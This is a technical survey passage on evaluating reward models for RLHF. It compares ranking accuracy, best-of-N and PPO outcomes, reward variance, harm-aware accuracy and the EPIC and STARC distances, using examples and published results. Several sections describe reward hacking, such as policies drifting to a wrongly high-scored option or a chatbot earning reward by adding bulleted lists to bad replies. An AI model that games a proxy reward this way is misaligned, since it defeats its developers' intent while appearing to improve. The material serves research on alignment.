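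The rollout method can still be used, with people judging the trained chatbots. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this as the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. The usual shortcut is to count how often the reward model agrees with human judgments.

### What accuracy measures and ignores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines ranking accuracy for a prompt x and a distribution over pairs of replies:

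accuracy = P( sign[R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′)] = sign[R(x, y) − R(x, y′)] ).

Ranking accuracy on a prompt is the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average across them.

Accuracy stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores for each prompt, such as adding a constant, multiplying by 100 or cubing every score. The change can differ between prompts. Many of these changes alter the ordering of policies. In the three-option example, a proxy that scores options a, b and c at 1, 0.999 and 0 would have an accuracy of 100%. Yet a policy that picks option a 99.9% of the time and option c otherwise has the same proxy return as one that always picks option b. Training could move from the first policy to the second, and the true return would fall from 0.999 to 0.5.

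Accuracy also weights each pair by how often it occurs in the test data, regardless of how often the optimized policy will produce those replies. Suppose we draw two options from the data in the original example and redraw if they are the same. The pair a and b comes up 96% of the time, and the proxy orders it correctly. The proxy gets both pairs with c wrong, which make up the other 4%. Accuracy is 96%, while normalized regret is 1. If all three pairs counted equally, accuracy would be 33%.

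### The case for accuracy

For single replies, perfect accuracy on every possible pair does guarantee that the exact optimum has no regret, because the proxy's favorite reply is also the best one. Imperfect accuracy can be informative too. Wen and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two rewards, as in EPIC and STARC. Then

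accuracy = 1 − θ/180°.

An accuracy of 75% means an angle of 45 degrees, and on average half of any gain in proxy reward is real. At 90%, the angle is 18 degrees and about 90% of the gain is real. Under these assumptions, accuracy is as informative as EPIC, since each determines the other. The three-option proxy violates these assumptions because its error is one large mistake rather than noise. Its accuracy of 96% would imply a correlation of 0.99, but the actual correlation on the data is 0.73.

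The best evidence that accuracy works in practice comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which keeps them separate from the tests that the benchmark is supposed to predict. In five of the domains, a reward model has to score one right reply above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Its score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, so the size of errors matters a little.

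Malik and colleagues then tried 113 reward models in *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N replies from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They drew 16 replies per prompt on seven standard tests, including tests of math, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average test result was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model to generate the replies, because stronger ones were right so often that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

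### Reinforcement learning and lineage

The same benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the chatbot's lineage, were trained on similar prompts, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark. All nine produced chatbots with average test scores between 59.5 and 60.7, so above a modest level, higher reward model accuracy made no visible difference.

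Three other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but was trained differently afterward. They had the best benchmark scores and best-of-16 sampling results, but the chatbots trained with them barely improved. The cleanest comparison is between two reward models trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
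|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(A second Llama run with the same settings reached 55.8 after PPO.)

It is unclear why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor replies from the model they started from, but that alone hardly explains a gap of this size. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The evidence comes from three reward models and one chatbot, so it shows that a mismatch can ruin training but not how often this happens.

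Across the 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and PPO results. That figure depends on three very weak reward models, which the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72 with PPO results but still 0.66 with best-of-16 results. A benchmark that can identify a very bad reward model may therefore be no help in choosing between decent ones.

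### Why best-of-N and full training disagree

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. It keeps the top reply whether the margin is 0.01 or 100, so changes to the scores that preserve their order affect neither ranking accuracy nor the reply that best-of-N selects. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences between scores.

Best-of-N also stays close to the original model, because a reply gets only N chances to appear and its probability can therefore grow at most N-fold. For best-of-16, the coverage ratio K from the earlier discussion of occupancy weighting is at most 16 relative to the original model. PPO has no such limit. The table gives the results for the three-option example if the original policy picks each option as often as it occurs in the data.

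| N | Probability of ending up with c | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original policy) | 0.01 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy and its 96% accuracy are the same in every row. A developer who tests the proxy with best-of-16 sees a clear improvement over the original policy, but training to the optimum loses all of that improvement.

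To compare best-of-N with PPO, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs, not all independent. For each pair, they measured the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the true reward. The correlation between this fraction and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO without any penalty for leaving the original model. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes.

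The most useful test pairs also differed. For best-of-N, they paired a middling reply with a poor one. For PPO, they paired a good reply with a middling one, probably because training pushes the policy toward replies that the original model seldom gives. This may also be why taking the test replies from the model about to be trained didn't consistently help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on other models' replies may mislead, but a model's own replies also change during training.

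PPO adds complications that test pairs can't reveal. Accuracy on one category of prompts tended to predict best-of-N results in that category, but not PPO results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the replies to others. There are also proofs that a policy can learn very slowly even with an accurate reward model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing a reply. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

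The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare the stated reasons with reference explanations. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reasons, against 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In an example from the paper, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because the reply has a bulleted list. Such a reward model does well on a benchmark if the better replies tend to have lists, but a chatbot trained with it can earn reward by adding lists to bad replies.

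Lai and colleagues propose a *fidelity score*, which counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reasons are right. They correlated this score and ordinary label accuracy with the trained chatbots' average test results. The paper doesn't state how many reward models were included, but the published scores are consistent with seven (RRM-32B and six others) for every correlation. The table also gives the correlations for those six alone, calculated from the same scores.

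| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven models | Accuracy, six models | Fidelity, seven models | Fidelity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Accuracy's low correlations come mostly from one model, RRM-32B. It belongs in the analysis because a collapse is what a developer would want a benchmark to predict, but results that depend so heavily on one model are weak evidence. The seven models also had similar accuracy (72.9% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3), which makes a correlation hard to detect.

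The fidelity score does better either way, though the test favored it somewhat. Lai and colleagues trained two of the seven reward models specifically to give matching reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. The score also can't be used for the many reward models that output only a number.

### Matching the benchmark to the task

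Some of the disagreement between studies may come from testing reward models on the wrong material. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of questions about ten cultures, each in that culture's language, and compares it with a machine translation of the original RewardBench. The researchers used 17 reward models to train chatbots, then tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. Accuracy on the translated benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results (a correlation below about 0.32), while accuracy on the cultural benchmark explained more than 60% (above about 0.77). The cultural benchmark also predicted results better for best-of-16 sampling, which was tested with 20 reward models.

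This is the most encouraging result for accuracy under full reinforcement learning. It is somewhat at odds with the lineage finding, because Zhang and colleagues trained the same Tulu chatbot and their reward models also had various starting points. Perhaps lineage matters less for cultural knowledge than for the math and coding in the lineage study, but nobody seems to have tested this.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for matching, using a benchmark of individual users' preferences. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and later performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. The paper calls accuracy on the new benchmark a faithful predictor, which is too strong, because ranking six models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or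 more about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals describe how precisely it measured each model's accuracy, so they don't address the small number of models.

Adding up the errors differently may also help. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic scores, which focus on a reward model's weak spots, predict later performance better than averages do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise reports better predictions from accuracy measures that account for how much harm each error does.

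## Measures that take the starting policy and training into account

EPIC, STARC and ranking accuracy can each score a proxy without information about the starting policy or training method. Some researchers argue that no such score can predict the outcome of training. The same proxy may work well for one starting policy and badly for another, and it may raise the true return for a thousand updates before lowering it.

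### Shaping and ease of learning

EPIC and STARC assign distance zero to two rewards that differ only by shaping, even if one is sparse (almost always zero) and the other gives feedback at every step. Sparse rewards are often natural to specify, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a system learning from one has to explore without feedback until it happens to find the solution.

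Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and one wrong choice ends the episode. The reward is 1 for finishing. A policy that chooses at random finishes one episode in 2²⁰ on average, or about one in a million. Suppose the reward is then shaped, without discounting, using a potential that is k/20 after k correct choices and 0 when the episode ends. Each correct choice now gives an immediate reward of 1/20, and a wrong choice gives a negative reward that cancels the earlier ones. The total return is still 1 for a finished episode and 0 for a failed one.

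Whether the extra feedback helps depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates the return of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step, so a single correct first choice is enough for it to start learning that choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a proof that with a separate estimate for each state, shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimates to the potential. In that case, a designer could get the same benefit by changing the initial estimates instead of the reward.

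Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping doesn't change the average update of a basic policy gradient method, though it can make single updates noisier. From any choice onward, the shaping terms add up to minus the current state's potential whichever action the policy picks, so on average they favor no action. In the 20-choice task, the average update is equally tiny with and without shaping.

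The link with starting estimates also helps explain why shifting a potential by a constant can matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that with sparse rewards, a suitable shift reduces the mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates, so the system learns from less experience.

When training on a correct reward fails to produce a good policy, Gleave and colleagues would call the result a false negative. That label is reasonable for judging whether the reward is correct, but someone choosing a reward for a particular training run also needs to know whether the policy can learn from it.

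### When the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, checked how often this happens in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward in different proportions to get ten proxies, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behavior to the exact optimum. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. (The figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it doesn't carry over to real tasks.)

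Their explanation uses the polytope of occupancy measures. Inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy return is to move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

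The turn appears in a variant of the three-option example where the proxy is right about a and c but wrong about b, and all three start with equal probability. Training first shifts probability from c to both a and b. Once c's probability reaches zero, the path turns toward whichever of a and b has the higher proxy reward.

| Proxy reward for b (true reward 0.5) | Angle | True return at the start | When c reaches zero | At the end |
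|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 39° | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 19° | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires a bound θ on the angle between the two rewards, measured as in the standard STARC distance. Training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ · (length of the canonical proxy reward).

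If φ is the angle between the step and the proxy reward, the left side is cos φ times the length of the canonical proxy. Some reward within angle θ of the proxy is more than 90 degrees from the step exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The rule therefore stops training as soon as the step would lower the return under at least one possible true reward.

In both rows of the table, the gain per unit of distance after the turn is 0.14, below the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.24, so the rule stops training at the turn. This is the best point on the path in the first row, but in the second, stopping there loses 0.22 of true return, because some rewards within 19 degrees of the proxy rank b above a. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, as it does on the steepest path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any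 point on the path (for true rewards of a fixed length).

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every run, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller for small angles. Since four out of five runs had no fall to prevent, training to the end would often have been better. The researchers recommend the method only where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large environment, and a correct bound θ on the angle. If θ is too small, the fall can be as bad as without the rule, whereas too large a value only stops training earlier than necessary.

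A more promising use, which they only begin to explore, is to collect more information about the true reward at the stopping point and then continue training.

### How a softmax policy moves

The steepest path is an idealization. In the original three-option example, where the proxy gives c a reward of 2, the angle is 131 degrees, so following the proxy's direction through the triangle of policies lowers the true return from the start. A language model would take a different path. It turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives the speed at which policy gradient training changes these scores. If every option has its own independent score, the score of option y changes at the rate

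p(y) · (R̂(y) − average proxy reward),

where p(y) is the current probability of y. Suppose the policy starts with the proportions in the data, so that the average proxy reward is 0.765.

| Option | Probability | Proxy reward minus average | Rate of change of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.235 | 0.118 |
| b | 0.49 | −0.265 | −0.130 |
| c | 0.01 | 1.235 | 0.012 |

Option c has by far the largest advantage, but the policy picks it so rarely that its score rises only a tenth as fast as a's. At first, training mostly moves probability from b to a. In a numerical solution of the equations, the true return rises from 0.745 to a peak of about 0.99 at time 110, where one unit of time is ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of c then grows, passing one half at about time 215, and the true return falls toward 0.

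A developer who stopped at time 100 would have a nearly perfect policy.

### Reward variance

The same formula shows how training can stall. Each score changes at a rate equal to a probability times a deviation from the average reward, so no score changes quickly if all the likely replies get nearly the same proxy reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures how much the rewards differ by using the *reward variance*, the variance of the proxy's rewards over a given policy's replies to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random replies.

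The first theorem in the paper concerns the time that policy gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This time is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance taken under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, and for any language model that chooses its words with softmax. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, which stops the gradient from recovering quickly.

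Accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. According to the second theorem, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one only has to give a single good reply a much higher reward than everything else. In the three-option example, a proxy that gives a, b and c rewards of 0.501, 0.5 and 0 is perfectly accurate, but the gap between a's score and b's initially grows about 450 times more slowly than under the true reward. Rescaling the two rewards to the same variance still leaves a factor of about 87, because most of the proxy's variance comes from the rare option c.

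The third theorem is the strongest argument against distances that ignore the starting policy. It constructs two reward models and two groups of starting policies, where all the policies have the same expected true reward. Training with the first reward model is fast for one group and arbitrarily slow for the other, and the second reward model does the reverse. A distance that ignores the starting policy ranks the two reward models the same way for both groups, so it fails to favor the faster one for at least one group. This result concerns the speed of training, not where it ends up. The second and third theorems also assume a separate score for every reply and exact gradients.

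To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six proxies. Five were ordinary reward models, each trained on a different mix of Pythia's own replies and data from a standard dataset. They made the sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The true reward was a strong reward model that stood in for human judgment.

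| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own replies | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own replies | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own replies | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

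Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward did worse than training on one of the proxies. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own replies had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

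Those correlations come from six proxies, and the squeezed one accounts for much of the contrast. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own replies rank the five ordinary reward models identically, so the experiment can't show which matters more among those models. It does show that very low variance can limit how well a perfectly accurate reward trains the policy.

A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, as the third theorem suggests. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model. High variance speeds up training in whatever direction the proxy favors, so the proxy reward rose most with RM-Gemma-2B, but this reward model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

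Low variance is hard to fix. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and rescaling didn't change the pattern in preliminary tests. Apart from any effect on speed, more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less departure from the starting policy. With long training, the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

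### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* goes further and classifies individual errors by what they do to training.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad reply scores above the best one | Harmful: reward hacking |
| A bad reply gets a middling score and starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful: training can stall |
| A reply other than the best gets a wrong score below the starting policy's average | Benign |
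| A reply that the starting policy rarely gives gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre reply gets a low score and starts out likelier than the best one | Beneficial: training avoids a stall |

An example from one of the paper's experiments explains the surprising result in the last row. The best reply has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre reply has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad replies, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre reply's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best reply's score rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre reply therefore becomes more likely and the best reply less likely. Once the average approaches 0.8, almost all replies earn about the average, and progress nearly stops.

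Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre reply a reward of −1. The average reward drops to −0.9. The best reply's score then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre reply's score falls, so the policy moves directly to the best reply.

The example also shows that higher reward variance at the start does not guarantee faster training. The starting variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the faulty proxy, yet the policy trains faster with the proxy. Under the true reward, the variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre reply.

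The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best reply starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes time of order p^(−14/13) or more, while training on the faulty proxy takes at most order 1/p. But the proven ratio between these times is modest. It grows like p^(−1/13), which is about 3 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that changing one reply's score doesn't affect the others. If the best and the mediocre reply are similar, raising one also raises the other, so the delay may disappear. If they are extremely similar, scoring the mediocre reply low may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one.

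A similar stall occurred when a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-credit reward could leave the model following only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. But the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs in that setting, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction.

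### Harm-aware accuracy

The classification suggests a fix to the ranking accuracy measure. *Harm-aware accuracy* does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every reply that should have lost scores below the starting policy's average for that prompt, since training will usually make such replies less likely. Estimating the average requires sampling a few replies per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

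The researchers used 13 reward models to train each of four language models, and used another reward model in place of the true reward. The table gives the rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, between accuracy and the gain in true reward. The last two columns cover a single reward model, InternLM2-1.8B.

| Starting model | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Change in true reward with InternLM2 | Change with the other 12 |
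|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.22 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.95 | +0.35 to +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.28 | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.97 | +2.01 to +2.26 |

Harm-aware accuracy helps clearly for the two Llama models and hardly at all for the other two. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence, because a random ranking would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Giving more weight to likely replies didn't consistently help. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 did considerably worse than accuracy measured on the training prompts. Robust evaluation remains an open problem, according to the paper.

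InternLM2 best shows how much the starting policy matters. Its plain accuracy was 82.8% in every row, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model, but after the smaller Llama was trained with it, that model's replies beat the original's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did little to predict this failure. It ranked InternLM2 sixth for Qwen and tied for eighth for the smaller Llama. Rank correlations also hide the size of such a failure, because they treat a collapse the same as any other last place.

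### Longer and stronger optimization

A defender of worst-case distances can reply that all of this describes early training. With the same proxy, starting policy and algorithm, the policy in the three-option example is nearly perfect at time 110 but mostly picks c by time 220. A developer who can't observe the true reward can't tell when it has peaked, because the proxy reward keeps rising throughout. The STARC distance of 0.91 indicates the risk before training begins.

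*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* supports this point. It proves that wrong scores for rare replies barely change the trained policy, but only up to a time limit. The maximum starting probability it allows for those replies shrinks exponentially as the limit grows. For the three-option example, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within 5 percentage points of the one trained on the true reward only until about time 0.16. The errors actually stay harmless for far longer, but nobody has a general bound that would let a developer rely on this.

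A measurement tied to one starting policy is also no longer valid when that policy changes. Developers reuse reward models on newer chatbots, train for longer when they have more computing power, and apply best-of-N sampling to the finished model. Each of these practices can make a rare error common.

The reply is weaker against the findings on speed, because a worst-case distance does not limit how long an improvement takes. Even when two rewards are at distance zero, training can succeed with one and never get started with the other. Developers who stop after a few passes through the data, as is common with chatbots, may never reach the region where the worst case applies. For them, a short trial run with the actual starting policy, checked against fresh human judgments, would probably be more informative than either a distance or harm-aware accuracy. It would also have exposed a collapse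 like the one with InternLM2.

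## Which regret a distance should bound

EPIC is a distance meant to hold in any environment, and STARC is a family of distances for a known environment. Both have theorems showing that a small distance means a small regret, but the theorems bound different quantities, so EPIC and STARC can give completely different results for the same two rewards.

| | EPIC's original bound | STARC's bound |
|---|---|---|
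| Policies | The best policy for each reward | Any two policies, if the second has at least as high a proxy return |
| Unit of regret | ‖R‖₂, the root-mean-square size of the true reward | max J − min J, the range of achievable true returns |

The difference in the first row matters less, since the extended EPIC bound of Skalse and colleagues covers the same pairs of policies as STARC's, with one constant for all transition probabilities. The unit matters more, because they also proved that EPIC gives no such bound on normalized regret in any environment. However large the constant, some pair of rewards has a tiny EPIC distance and a normalized regret of 1.

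### Heads or tails

A small example shows how both results can be true. At each step, a system picks one of two actions, and a fair coin then lands heads or tails regardless of the action. The state is how the coin last landed. The action a and the coin c are each coded as +1 or −1, with heads as +1. The true reward is 100·a·c + a, and the proxy is 100·a·c − a.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
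| True reward, action +1 | 101 | −99 | 1 |
| True reward, action −1 | −101 | 99 | −1 |
| Proxy, action +1 | 99 | −101 | −1 |
| Proxy, action −1 | −99 | 101 | 1 |

A policy can't influence the coin, so only the averages matter. The best policy for the proxy always picks −1. This is the worst policy for the true reward, so its normalized regret is 1.

With equal weight on all states and actions, EPIC's canonical form leaves both rewards unchanged because the average reward from either state is zero. The correlation is (100² − 1)/(100² + 1) = 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is 0.01. This distance is small because the shared term is much larger than the term that decides which action is better. STARC averages over next states first, which removes the shared term and leaves a and −a. These are exact opposites, so the standard STARC distance is 1.

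If a larger number M replaces 100, normalized regret stays at 1, but the EPIC distance is 1/√(M² + 1), which goes to zero as M grows. No constant multiple of the distance can therefore bound normalized regret. The size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, is √(M² + 1), so multiplying it by the distance gives 1 for every M. With γ = 0.9 and a random starting state, the coverage ratio K is 2, and EPIC's original bound is 16 × 2 × 1 × 10 = 320. The actual regret is 20. The bound is correct but uninformative, because every policy's true return lies between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20 anyway.

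The general proof follows the same plan. Skalse and colleagues take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add the same large next-state redistribution to each. In a deterministic environment, this shared part changes the reward only on transitions that can't happen. The proof applies to every distance that, like EPIC, removes only shaping and scale, whatever norms it uses.

‖R‖₂ is also a poor unit because it changes with shaping. Adding 1,000 to every reward in the coin task raises ‖R‖₂ from 100 to about 1,005 and makes the bound ten times looser, though the distance and the regret stay the same. Using the size of the canonical reward instead is an easy fix for this, but the shared term in the coin task survives canonicalization, so that problem remains.

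### Rewards that agree in every environment

EPIC can also overstate the potential regret. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a pair of rewards under which only one action in one state, x, earns anything. The first reward gives 1 if the system stays in x and 0.5 if it moves to y. The second gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. If the action can lead to x or y, its expected reward is positive under both, so both rank policies by how often they take it in x, with discounting. If it always leads elsewhere, every policy earns zero under both. In either case, optimizing one reward instead of the other causes no regret.

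With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36. That is 36 times the distance between the two coin rewards, which disagree about every choice.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem that shaping terms are the only terms safe to add to *any* reward. The swap amounts to adding −0.5 for staying and 0.5 for moving, which is harmless here but would make some policies better than others if added to a reward of zero everywhere.

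So EPIC isn't complete, and Skalse and colleagues note that this is true for almost any definition of regret. This is a defect even by EPIC's own standard of comparing rewards across all environments. It is milder than the defect in the coin example, because a designer who trusts the distance of 0.36 may reject a good reward but won't deploy a bad one.

### When the environment changes

EPIC can be defended on the grounds that Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance for unseen environments, where the coin might not be fair or might be under the system's control. Suppose action +1 turns the coin to heads and action −1 leaves it as it is. The term 100·a·c, which the two rewards share, then determines almost all of the reward. If the coin starts on heads, the proxy's best policy is also best for the true reward. If it starts on tails, that policy earns 99 per step instead of 101. The normalized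 regret is about 0.5%, which fits an EPIC distance of 0.01 quite well.

Even when the coin lands heads with the same probability p after either action, the two rewards conflict only if p is between 49.5% and 50.5%.

Reversing the shared term instead of the small one gives the mirror image, where STARC for the fair coin misses the danger.

| Rewards compared | EPIC distance | STARC distance, fair coin | STARC distance, coin always heads |
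|---|---|---|---|
| 100·a·c + a and 100·a·c − a | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 100·a·c + a and −100·a·c + a | 0.9999 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is a small example of Skalse and Abate's result that two rewards at distance zero in one environment can be at the maximum distance in another. Their theorem requires only that the two environments' transition probabilities differ in a single state.

Some kinds of control leave the conflict in place. If action +1 always gives heads and action −1 always gives tails, the true reward is 101 or 99 per step, and the proxy's best policy gets 99. That is a total loss by normalized regret, but a loss of only about 2% relative to the size of the reward. The 2% depends on where zero is set, since subtracting 100 from every reward turns 101 and 99 into 1 and −1 without changing the difference between the policies. Whether 2 per step is a little or a lot depends on what the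 designer could gain or lose elsewhere, and neither distance includes that information.

The first row of the table shows that a distance that doesn't depend on the environment can't give both bounds in every environment. With a fair coin, the two rewards order policies in reverse, so a sound distance between them must be positive. With a coin that always lands heads, they order policies identically, so a complete distance must be zero. A distance that doesn't depend on the coin has the same value in both cases, so it can't meet both requirements.

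Gleave and colleagues' argument against a lower bound in every environment relies on a random next state and needs a small correction. The fair coin is such an environment, but its policies earn different returns. The argument does hold when rewards depend only on the state, and this case is enough to rule out the bound. A useful distance has to separate such a reward from its negative, but regret is zero here, so the distance can't be a lower bound on it.

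Skalse and Abate call the standard STARC distance the "right" way to quantify the difference between rewards. For one known environment that is a fair claim, up to the constants. For an unknown later one it doesn't apply, and there EPIC's failure to be complete is partly a failure to do the impossible. (Only partly, because the swapped rewards agree everywhere.)

### Between one environment and all of them

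Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle position. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a stated set of environments if its optimal policy in each environment loses at most ε of true return. (Returns in their setting include a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the optimal policy unique.) They prove that a reward learned from one expert can transfer to environments close to the expert's own, and that a reward learned from two or more experts can transfer to any environment if the experts' environments differ enough.

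The requirement that the experts' environments differ enough is demanding, as one of the paper's examples shows. The true reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the learned reward is its negative. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second expert's environment, one action in one state shifts the odds slightly. Both experts are therefore optimal or nearly optimal under the learned reward, so their data provide little evidence of the mistake. In a third environment, where the system can choose to stay in the good state, the regret is about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 10. Under an earlier criterion, which assumed perfect knowledge of the experts' policies, the first two environments would have counted as different enough.

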